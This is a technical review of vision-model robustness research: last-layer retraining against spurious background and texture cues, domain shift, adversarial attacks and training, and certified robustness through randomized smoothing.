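| Half match the bird | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| All grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Removing the background raised the usual network's accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%, within two points of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even the network trained without pictures of birds in the wrong setting reached 94%. Both the usual network and this one had learned features that identify the bird, but the background was overriding them.

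The class scores were also nearly additive. The score for a bird on a background was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which suggests that the network processes the two almost independently. A new head can then remove the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

Retraining the head did about as well as removing the backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network and needs group labels for every training image, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. But retraining the head lowered accuracy on the common groups. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. The new head largely ignores backgrounds, which are useful evidence when they match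 the class.

Retraining more layers did not help. Fine-tuning a whole ImageNet-trained network on the balanced images reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. This fits the finding from surgical fine-tuning that the last layer is the best one to retrain for this kind of failure. But retraining only the head requires an extractor with good features. When the extractor was trained only on the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, with no ImageNet pretraining, retraining the head reached just 53.9%.

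### ImageNet pictures on new backgrounds

Waterbirds is artificial, with bird photographs pasted onto unrelated scenes, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. To test its reliance on backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which groups 45,000 ImageNet training pictures into nine broad classes. One version places each object on the background of a randomly chosen picture.

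The old 1,000-class head did not fit the nine classes, so the baseline was a new head trained on unaltered pictures. It classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background and 86% on random backgrounds. The extractor had evidently learned to recognise many of the objects that the baseline head misclassified on misleading backgrounds.

Heads trained on the randomised pictures did better on random backgrounds, on black ones and on paintings used as backgrounds. When half of the training pictures were unaltered, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only slightly. Two further measurements show how far the influence of the background declined:

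| Head trained on | Predictions unchanged when the background changes (%) | Predictions that match the background instead of the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 87.5 | 14.8 |
| Random backgrounds | 92.4 | 11.2 |
| Both | 93.1 | 11.7 |

The new heads removed only about a quarter of the cases in which the prediction followed the background, a much smaller repair than on Waterbirds. However, Kirichenko and colleagues did not tune the training settings here, and better settings might have removed more. The new heads also helped little on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, where the background is not the main change.

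### ImageNet pictures without their texture

ImageNet networks often classify an object by its texture, where a person would use its shape. They tend to classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, for example. Shape bias is the share of these conflicting pictures that a network classifies by shape. An earlier project also produced Stylized ImageNet, which repaints every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting, keeping the shapes but replacing the original textures.

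Kirichenko and colleagues trained new 1,000-class heads for the frozen ResNet-50 on 1.2 million stylised pictures, either alone or with the same number of clean ones. With the features stored in advance, 100 epochs of training in batches of 10,000 took minutes on one graphics processor. The table compares these heads with whole networks trained on the same kinds of pictures. All figures are percentages, and the ImageNet-C column averages accuracy over 19 distortions, including the four usually reserved for tuning.

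| Layers trained | Training pictures | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | clean | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| Head only | stylised | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| Head only | clean and stylised | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |
| All | stylised | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| All | clean and stylised | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| All | clean and stylised, then clean | 20.5 | 76.8 | 25.6 | 42.3 |

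This experiment is very close to retraining a head on noisy ImageNet. It used altered copies of the full training set, a frozen extractor and a test on ImageNet-C, and differed mainly in the kind of alteration. Retraining only the head on clean and stylised pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 0.9 points, about 15% of the 5.9-point gain from training the whole network on them. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points in both cases.

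On ImageNet-R, by contrast, retraining only the head gained 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for retraining the whole network. Its drawings and sculptures change an object's texture but usually leave its outline clear, and the original extractor apparently already had features for those outlines.

Leaving out the clean pictures was a mistake. The head trained only on stylised pictures lost 10.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 points on ImageNet-C. (A figure caption in the paper describes this head as more robust to ImageNet-C than the original, which the averages contradict.)

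Greater reliance on shape does not guarantee robustness to distortion either. The whole network trained only on stylised pictures had by far the highest shape bias, but it was less accurate on ImageNet-C than the original network. The network that finished its training on clean pictures had the lowest shape bias, but it was 2.5 points more accurate than the original on ImageNet-C. Its features evidently kept some of the benefit of the earlier training even after its shape bias had disappeared.

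The result was more encouraging for a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. Training a new head on clean and stylised pictures raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 52.0% on ImageNet-C and from 79.2% to 79.7% on clean pictures, but did not improve it on ImageNet-R. Kirichenko and colleagues give no ImageNet-C average for a head retrained on clean pictures alone, so part of the 2.3-point gain may come from the retraining itself rather than the stylised pictures. Still, the result suggests that head retraining may improve accuracy on distorted pictures more when the extractor is better.

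### New domains, with and without labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same argument about new domains, but they needed labelled images from the test domain to gain 10 to 15 points from a new head. They conclude that a small number of such images would be enough, though their standard split puts 80% of each domain's images in the training part. The experiment therefore shows that the features were good enough, but not how many labels are needed to use them.

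They also propose a way of fitting the head without any labels from the test domain, Domain-Adjusted Regression or DARE. If x now stands for an image's features and $\Sigma_e$ for the table of feature variances and covariances in training domain e, the method replaces x with

$$\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x$$

DARE adjusts each training domain's features so that they are uncorrelated and every feature has the same variance in every domain. It also requires the head to give all classes equal scores on each domain's average features, so that a shift in that average does not favour any class. For a new domain, DARE uses the average of the training domains' adjustments.

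*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) retrained heads on three of the same benchmarks, using labels from the test domain. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the four possible test domains.

| Benchmark | Ordinary head, no test-domain labels | DARE, no test-domain labels | New head, with test-domain labels |
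|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.9 | 91.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 69.2 | 76.6 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |

The last column comes from separate training runs, so the gaps are approximate. Even so, most of the benefit depends on having labels from the new domain. DARE gained about three points at best and nothing on VLCS.

Someone retraining against noise can make labelled examples by distorting pictures that already have labels, without labelling new ones. But those examples represent the new camera or weather only as well as the distortion does.

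Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that different domains need quite different heads. They fitted the best linear head for each VLCS domain and measured the cosine similarity between the heads' weights, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. Average similarities ranged from 0.20 to 0.44 before DARE's adjustment and from 0.59 to 0.72 after it. A head trained on both clean and noisy pictures may face a similar conflict, which the adjustment could reduce if the system can tell which pictures are noisy.

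### Features that respond to two things at once

Le and colleagues, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied Deep Feature Reweighting to medical images. The task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign pictures showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones did, so every lesion pictured with a patch was benign, even though the patch had nothing to do with the diagnosis. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto some of the malignant pictures used for retraining and testing.

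| Group | Original head (%) | Retrained head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the original network's worst group, from 64.4% to 85.8%. But the worst group after retraining was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. On pictures without patches, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of the change on these pictures came from the network answering "malignant" more often, as one would expect when the retraining set has equal numbers of both classes and the original training set had more than seven benign pictures for each malignant one.

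The patched pictures are also hard to interpret. Pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion did not make the original network call it benign more often. After retraining, accuracy in both classes was much higher with a patch than without one. The new head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since all the pasted ones were on malignant lesions. If so, the balanced set introduced a new misleading feature, but Le and colleagues did not test this.

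Their main objection rests on maps of the image regions that activate each feature. Some features responded only to patches, and the new head gave them zero weight. Others responded only to lesions. A third kind responded to the patch when one was present and to the lesion otherwise, and some of these kept large weights in the new head. A linear head can't separate the two responses because it can only scale the feature as a whole. The researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not hold for other datasets.

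### When ordinary training learns the useful features badly

Ye and colleagues work out when this mixing should prevent a new head from succeeding. They call a feature core if its relation to the label is the same in training and testing, and spurious if the relation changes. A feature's "noise" here means how much it disagrees with the label during training, not how grainy the image is. In the Waterbirds training set, about 5% of backgrounds disagree with the bird, so the background has 5% noise, while the bird has almost none.

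In their model, the label is a core signal s plus noise of variance $\eta_c^2$. During training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance $\eta_s^2$. At test time only its noise remains. The predictor with the lowest training error gives the core signal a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

and the spurious feature a weight of 1 − α. Ordinary training therefore relies more on whichever of the two is less noisy.

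Head retraining succeeds when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. For a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, Ye and colleagues prove that the error after retraining is then at most $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the lowest possible. When the core noise is larger, they prove a lower limit on the error, which can be far above the optimum.

For example, suppose a network has merged both signals into one feature, which a new head can only rescale, and s has a variance of 1. If $\eta_c^2$ is 0.04 and $\eta_s^2$ is 0.36, then α is 0.9 and the retrained error is 11% above the lowest possible. If we swap the values of $\eta_c^2$ and $\eta_s^2$, α is 0.1. The feature at test time is then one tenth of the core signal plus nine tenths of the spurious noise, so the head cannot enlarge one without the other. The best rescaling leaves about three times the lowest possible error.

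To test the condition, they flipped some Waterbirds labels, which made the bird a less reliable guide to the label, and kept the background's noise at 5%. On the worse of the two backgrounds, a new head on the trained extractor scored 95.0% with no labels flipped and 87.6% with 10% flipped. The new head was also trained on flipped labels, but they explain little of the drop, because a head on ImageNet features that had not been trained on Waterbirds scored 93.2% and 93.1% in the same two tests. Training the extractor on Waterbirds began to lower accuracy when the bird's noise reached 6%, just above the background's 5%, as the theory predicts.

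Their remedy, Freeze then Train, preserves some of the features learned before the training on birds. Without using labels, it selects the directions in which the pretrained features vary most and freezes them, then trains the remaining features as usual. With a quarter of the features frozen and 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 92.4%.

### How few group labels are enough

Deep Feature Reweighting needs someone to label the background of every picture in the retraining set. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested ways of choosing these pictures that need fewer of these labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

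| Pictures used to retrain the head | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pictures | 88.0 | 41.9 |
| Equal numbers from each class | 92.6 | 73.7 |
| Those on which two versions of the network disagree most | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 92.4 | 87.0 |

Balancing the classes needs no group labels, and across these datasets and two text datasets it reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy achieved by balancing the groups. In the held-out Waterbirds pictures, each class already has equal numbers of both backgrounds, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. CelebA is a harder test, and a gap of 13 points remained there.

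Selecting pictures by disagreement closed most of that gap. LaBonte and colleagues compared the final network with a copy saved early in training and picked the pictures on which the two predictions differed most. These included an unusually large share of the rare groups. The method needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out pictures, and sometimes for only 20 pictures, but the researchers still used a small set of group labels to choose its settings.

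When the researchers varied the number of worst-group examples, the first quarter of them produced an average of 67% of the total improvement. On CelebA, that quarter was only 23 pictures of blond men.

Retraining the head does not guarantee protection against a misleading feature that nobody has noticed. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) built a dataset with two misleading features and provided group labels for only one. Methods that relied less on those labels performed better when both features were present. Their own method uses no group labels and retrains the head on the images with the highest and lowest loss in each class. A head retrained on one distortion has a similar limitation, because its training images give no information about distortions that nobody anticipated.

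### Why noise is a harder case

Placing a duck in a forest leaves the duck's own pixels unchanged, whereas noise changes every pixel, including those that show the duck. If u(bird) and v are the separate contributions to the features, the near-additive scores on Waterbirds suggest that

$$\varphi(x) \approx u(\text{bird}) + v(\text{background})$$

A head for which Wv is close to zero ignores the background and still receives all the information about the bird. With noise n, the features are instead

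$$\varphi(x+n) = \varphi(x) + \Delta(x,n)$$

where the disturbance Δ depends on both the picture and the noise pattern. Some of it may point in the same directions that distinguish a goldfish from a shark. Lowering the weights on those directions suppresses the noise and the evidence together, as it did in the two-feature example, where the best head stopped at 93%.

The ImageNet results fit this account. The new head gained nearly as much as the whole network on drawings and sculptures, but only 0.9 of a possible 5.9 points (15%) on distorted pictures. A head trained on noise should gain more on noise than one trained on stylised pictures, so 15% is not an upper limit for the method. The results do show that the same extractor can support a good head for one kind of change and a poor one for another.

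Ye and colleagues did not study distortion, but their analysis suggests another limit to retraining the head. On clean photographs, fine detail may predict the class more reliably than the broad shapes and colours that survive heavy noise. Ordinary training would then favour the detail and learn the shapes and colours weakly or mixed with other features. A new head can give the shapes and colours more weight, but it can't separate them from detail that the extractor has combined with them.

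## Tests under deliberate attack

Retraining the head on noisy images prepares it only for random noise. An attacker computes the most damaging change for a particular image and network, so the head's accuracy on noisy images is a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack.

### Average case and worst case

A linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The distance from a picture x to the boundary between the classes is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where length means the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, this distance is 1, and an attacker can make any change of length up to 2. The attacker can move the picture straight towards the boundary and cross it after using half the allowed length, so the attack always succeeds.

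In d dimensions, a random change from the same region has only about 1/√d of its length along the direction to the decision boundary. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, and the square root of that is about 388, so a random change of length 2 moves the picture only about 0.005 towards the boundary or away from it. The classifier's average accuracy on this picture over the small region is therefore practically 100%, even though its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

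*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest successful attack before it causes errors. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same scaling for Gaussian noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends it to networks whose class boundaries curve only slightly, and to attackers who can use only m randomly chosen directions. Such an attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest successful attack, so with even 100 random directions, the change can be about a tenth as long as the random noise needed to cause errors.

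Researchers usually limit either the total length of the change or the change to each pixel value, often to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Within that limit, an attack program follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, in several small steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly. Adversarial training computes such attacks during training and fits the network to them. For a linear head on a frozen extractor, the goal is

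$$\min_{W,b}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(W\varphi(x+\delta)+b,\,y\big)\Big]$$

Taking the maximum over δ keeps the loss convex in W and b, so training still cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum as long as the program finds the worst δ every time. So if adversarial head retraining fails despite a strong training attack and a long schedule, the frozen features are the likely cause.

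### Retraining before or after a cut-off

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested which layers have to change. They split VGG and ResNet networks into six modules at the points where image resolution drops. They trained a whole network on either clean or attacked images, then chose a cut-off and reset all the modules on one side of it to random weights. They retrained those modules on the other kind of image and kept the rest frozen. Resetting and retraining only the final module is head retraining.

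They used VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with 9,469 training images. Training lasted 300 epochs, with seven-step attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and half of each adversarial retraining batch stayed clean. The test attack took 200 steps. The results on CIFAR-10 were the same for all four networks:

| Original training | Modules retrained | Retraining images | Outcome |
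|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | early | attacked and clean | robust |
| Clean images | late only | attacked and clean | not robust |
| Attacked images | first two | clean | robustness lost |
| Attacked images | late only | clean | robustness kept |

A network was robust only if its early layers had been trained on attacked images. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. Training lasted 300 epochs, so too short a schedule probably doesn't explain why training the late layers on attacked images failed to make a network robust.

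Siddiqui and Breuel also ran a finer test on ResNet-18, moving the cut-off one layer at a time. The first layer gave the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after the seventh. They then tried every combination of modules, and no mixture of early and late ones worked better than a single cut. Median robust accuracy fell whenever the initial modules lacked adversarial training.

Later modules mattered more on Imagenette, which has larger pictures. On the full ImageNet set, the three middle modules also mattered a lot, although robustness was still poor when retraining left out the first two. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that objects in larger pictures cover more pixels, so a layer has to combine information from a wider area, and that the early modules of a ResNet-50 hold too few of its weights. Their conclusion that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient therefore fits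 CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet. The ImageNet evidence is also thinner, because it comes from ResNet-50 alone, with a single-step training attack of up to 4/255 and no clean images in the retraining batches.

They then plotted the features of clean and attacked images at four depths of a ResNet-50. In the conventionally trained network, the two sets already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. The attacks had produced features unlike those of any clean image, instead of imitating the features of another class. A new head might learn to classify these unfamiliar features, but the attacker then computes new changes against that head, and the features move again. Random noise does not adapt in this way. In the adversarially trained network, the features of clean and attacked images nearly coincided.

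Two studies of other methods also suggest that the early layers matter for robustness. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) injected adversarial noise into the hidden layers of VGG-16 during training. Noise in the first three layers improved both robust accuracy and mCE, but adding it to more layers did not keep improving them. In *DeepProv* (2025), which repairs trained networks layer by layer, repairing a single layer produced about 85% of the improvement from repairing all layers, and the early layers gave the largest gains.

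### How much ordinary features can support

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tested adversarial head retraining on two transformer designs, ViT-B and Swin-B, each with one set of ImageNet weights from ordinary training and another from adversarial training. They trained new heads on attacked images from CIFAR-10 and from Caltech256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Robust accuracy stayed below 5% on both image sets with the ordinary weights, but averaged 42.0% for ViT-B and 45.9% for Swin-B with the adversarially trained weights.

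CLIP's extractor was trained on far more images than the ordinary ImageNet one but was no more robust. Full fine-tuning was the best of six methods when the extractor was ordinary. Methods that add or adjust a small number of weights inside the network all stayed below 20% on Caltech256.

In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) asked how much robustness a network can gain by rescaling ordinary features. They froze the convolutional layers of a ResNet-20 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and adversarially trained only its batch-normalisation layers, whose weights make up 0.15% of the network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with attacks of up to 8/255 on 1,000 test images.

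| What changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Batch-norm statistics | 93.6 | 0.1 |
| Batch-norm weights | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| Batch-norm weights and statistics | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| The same, plus the head and first layer | 73.1 | 31.8 |
| Everything | 82.3 | 41.6 |

Updating only the statistics gave no protection, and training the head to suit the new statistics did not help. Leaving the extractor in training mode would therefore not by itself help against attack, even though it can produce a large apparent gain on noisy images.

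Changing the batch-norm weights and statistics together gave about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training but lowered clean accuracy by 26 points. Walter and colleagues suggest that the layers learned to switch off the most fragile features. If so, the ordinary network must contain some fairly robust features. In a control with random convolutional features, adversarially training only the batch-norm layers gave 2% robust accuracy, which supports this explanation.

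A linear head can also switch features off by giving them zero weight, but only at the end of the network, after an attack has spread through every layer. The batch-norm layers can suppress a fragile feature at the depth where it arises. Also training the head and the first convolutional layer gained 2.3 points, little more than the sampling error for 1,000 images.

### A clean head on a robust extractor

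Two studies disagree about whether a new head trained only on clean images preserves the robustness of an already robust extractor.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, started from wide residual networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. They divided the network into 17 blocks, reset the last one, and trained it on clean images for 20,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.001. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on. Retraining only the final layers slightly raised robust accuracy, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

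The earlier claim rested on a single model, so Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) repeated the test on many more networks in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*. They froze each extractor and trained a new linear head on clean images for 15 epochs. They limited the total length of each attack's perturbation, using the same limit in training and testing. The table gives percentages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

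| Images | Attack length | Clean, old head | Clean, new head | Robust, old head | Robust, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 51.4 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 64.4 | 72.2 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 59.3 | 67.7 | 22.9 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 38.9 | 34.5 |
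| ImageNet | 5 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 27.8 | 22.1 |

The new heads were usually more accurate on clean images and less accurate under attack, and both effects grew with the size of the attack. The robust extractors evidently still contained fragile features that predict the class well. The old head had learned to avoid these features during adversarial training, but the new head, trained on clean images, was not penalized for using them.

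This effect can be large. Suppose a frozen extractor has two independent Gaussian features, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5, but an attacker can move it by 2. The best head for clean images has weights (1, 4) and is right 98.7% of the time on clean images but only 8% of the time under attack. On the same features, a head with weights (1, 0) is right 84% of the time on clean images and 82% under attack.

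Attack size explains part of the disagreement between the studies, since the new heads of Carletti and colleagues lost only about one point under small attacks. It probably does not explain all of it. The studies' attack limits are hard to compare directly, but the original robust accuracy of 45.8% that Shafahi and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 lies between the table's figures for attack lengths 1 and 2. The new heads in the table lost 4.7 and 13 points at those lengths, so one would expect Shafahi and colleagues to have found a loss of several points.

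Network width is not a promising explanation either. On ImageNet at attack length 3, the new head lost 4.0 points on a double-width ResNet-50 and 4.4 on the standard one. The training schedule may matter more. A linear head learns slowly from features that vary little, so one trained at a low learning rate may still rely mainly on the features that vary most. If adversarial training makes those features the robust ones, slow training would preserve robustness that a more fully trained head would lose. Neither study tested this explanation.

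Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove how the extractor and the head together determine robustness. If $s_k$ is the score of class k, $W_k$ its row of weights and y the class that the network chooses, its answer stays the same under a change δ whenever

$$\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\| \le \min_{j\ne y}\frac{s_y-s_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|}$$

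The extractor alone determines the left side, and the head affects only the right. Suppose the goldfish score exceeds the shark score by 3 and the weight rows for the two classes differ by a vector of length 2. An attack that moves the features by less than 1.5 cannot change the prediction from goldfish to shark. Doubling every weight gives no extra protection, because it doubles both the score gap and the difference between the rows. A new head adds protection only if its weights point in better directions in feature space.

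The condition is cautious because it assumes that the features move in the direction most harmful to the head, so many images that fail it are safe in practice. Nern and colleagues also show that penalizing large weights reduces how much an attack raises the loss. With a new CIFAR-10 head on an extractor adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, the penalty cut the rise in cross-entropy under attack from 0.74 to 0.46 without changing the features. However, smaller weights make every answer less confident, so the attack did not necessarily change fewer answers.

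Robustness carries over less well when the new head is trained on a different dataset. Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then trained a new head for it on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy against attacks of up to 5/255 was 22.7%, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary extractor and 53.1% for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 throughout. Its accuracy on clean images was 88.3%, only two points below that of the ordinary extractor.

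Hua and colleagues found that on Caltech256, training only the head of a robust extractor on clean images gave at least 20 points more robust accuracy than any other method of clean fine-tuning. It had no clear advantage on CIFAR-10, where the features suited the new classes less well. Adversarially training the head first and then the rest of the network worked best, with robust accuracy averaging 2.4 points higher over five image sets than when starting from a random head. Kumar and colleagues recommend the same order of training for images unlike the training set.

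### Heads on diffusion features and the problem of evaluation

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step, so its features might resist small disturbances without adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to each CIFAR-10 picture, passed it through a frozen diffusion model and trained a small head on the model's internal features. One attention-based head had a clean accuracy of 81% and a reported robust accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. An ordinary fine-tuned transformer scored 97.9% on clean pictures and 0% under attack.

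Two other heads on the same features scored even higher under AutoAttack, at 53% and 56%. Hua and colleagues' heads on ordinary extractors had stayed below 5%, so these figures would be a large advance if they were correct. But there is reason to doubt them. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network withstands every attack in the collection, so the total should not exceed the score against any one of them. Yet the head with a reported 46.0% under AutoAttack scored only 33.4% against APGD, a type of attack that AutoAttack includes. One linear head scored 77% under a ten-step attack, 49% under a twenty-step version and 5% under AutoAttack.

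The defence adds new random noise each time it processes a picture. An attack may then fail because the evaluation did not account for this randomness, even though the features offer little protection. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the reported 46.0% could fall to 17.3% once the evaluation accounted for the randomness.

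They also tested a linear head on diffusion features with the added noise held fixed. It withstood very small changes better than an ordinary network but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Diffusion features were more useful for guiding the training of a whole network. Pulling a network's features towards those of a diffusion model during adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.4% to 64.1%. When Huang and colleagues instead took the guiding features from a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robustness fell, so features that suit noisy images do not necessarily help a network resist attack.

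A defence that uses no randomness can also look stronger than it is. Shafahi and colleagues put heads of different depths on an ordinary ImageNet extractor and trained them on clean CIFAR-100 images. Under their usual attack, robust accuracy rose from 0% for a linear head to 6.6% for one with five hidden layers. They suspected that the deeper head had merely left the attack without a usable gradient, and a different kind of attack reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. Anyone who reports that a retrained head resists attack therefore needs to test it with several kinds of attack designed for that system.

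### Guarantees from a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids this uncertainty by proving that no attack below a certain size can succeed. It also gives noise training a direct use against attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of a picture, add different Gaussian noise to each, classify them all with an ordinary network f, and return the most common answer:

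$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big), \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the share of copies that receive the most common answer and $p_B$ the share that receive the runner-up. The vote cannot change under any alteration of the picture shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5, and 90% of the copies come out as goldfish and the other 10% as shark, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. An attacker with that budget could change 1,000 pixel values by about 5 each on the 0–255 scale.

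The proof is based on the least favourable network that would produce the same vote. Altering the picture by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. The goldfish share falls fastest if the network's boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, in which case the share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, an alteration of length 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. The average accuracy on noisy copies of one picture thus gives a worst-case guarantee. The guarantee covers only the vote, and the network's answer for a single picture may be as easy to change as before.

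The noise is far longer than the attacks it protects against. At σ = 0.25, Gaussian noise on a 224-pixel picture has a length of about 97. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on noisy ImageNet and counted the pictures that the vote classified correctly with a proven radius of at least a given size:

| Noise σ | Accuracy without a radius requirement (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
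| 0.25 | 67 | 49 at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 37 at radius 1.0, and 19 at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 12 at radius 3.0 |

Certifying one picture required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Taking a vote over 100 noisy copies, without certifying the result, took 0.15 seconds.

### Whether a retrained head can supply the votes

The theorem holds for any network, but the vote is useful only if the network classifies most noisy copies correctly. A network trained on clean images usually does not, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise attributes the poor results of smoothing ordinary classifiers to their weakness under Gaussian noise.

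No published study seems to have certified a network after retraining only its head, but accuracy under noise limits how many pictures could be certified. Certification requires the right class to win more than half of the votes over a picture's noisy copies. If average accuracy over all noisy copies is q, the share of pictures that meet this condition is at most 2q. Ravula and colleagues found that a frozen CLIP extractor with a new head was 7.7% accurate at σ = 0.5 on 100 classes, so smoothing could correctly certify at most about 15% of the pictures, at any radius. For their frozen ResNet-101, which was 25.2% accurate, the limit is about 50%, and few pictures would have a large radius.

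At σ = 0.1, both frozen extractors supported about 75% accuracy, so smoothing might work for many pictures. But with 100,000 noisy copies, it can't prove a radius larger than about 3.8σ, which is 0.38 here. A newer extractor could do better at higher noise levels. The large transformer that Kim and colleagues tested correctly classified 76.6% of noisy ImageNet pictures, with σ between 0.2 and 0.44, using its original head.

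Small updates inside the extractor can also produce a suitable network. In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) adapted a ViT-B/16 transformer to Gaussian noise using either full fine-tuning, LoRA, small adapter modules, or prompts, which are trainable inputs added at each layer. They did not test training a new head alone. On ImageNet with the milder noise, certified accuracy was 62.4% for full fine-tuning and 61.1% for LoRA, but only 38.7% for prompts and 24.1% for adapters. With the stronger noise, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning, at 39.0% against 34.7%.

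LoRA trained about 81,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, whereas a linear head for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on this transformer has about 769,000. As with batch normalisation, the position of the trainable weights seems to matter more than their number. All the LoRA training images were noisy, and the resulting ImageNet networks had listed accuracies of only 3.9% and 1.0% on clean images. This low accuracy does not affect the vote, which uses only noisy copies, but it rules out using the same networks without smoothing.

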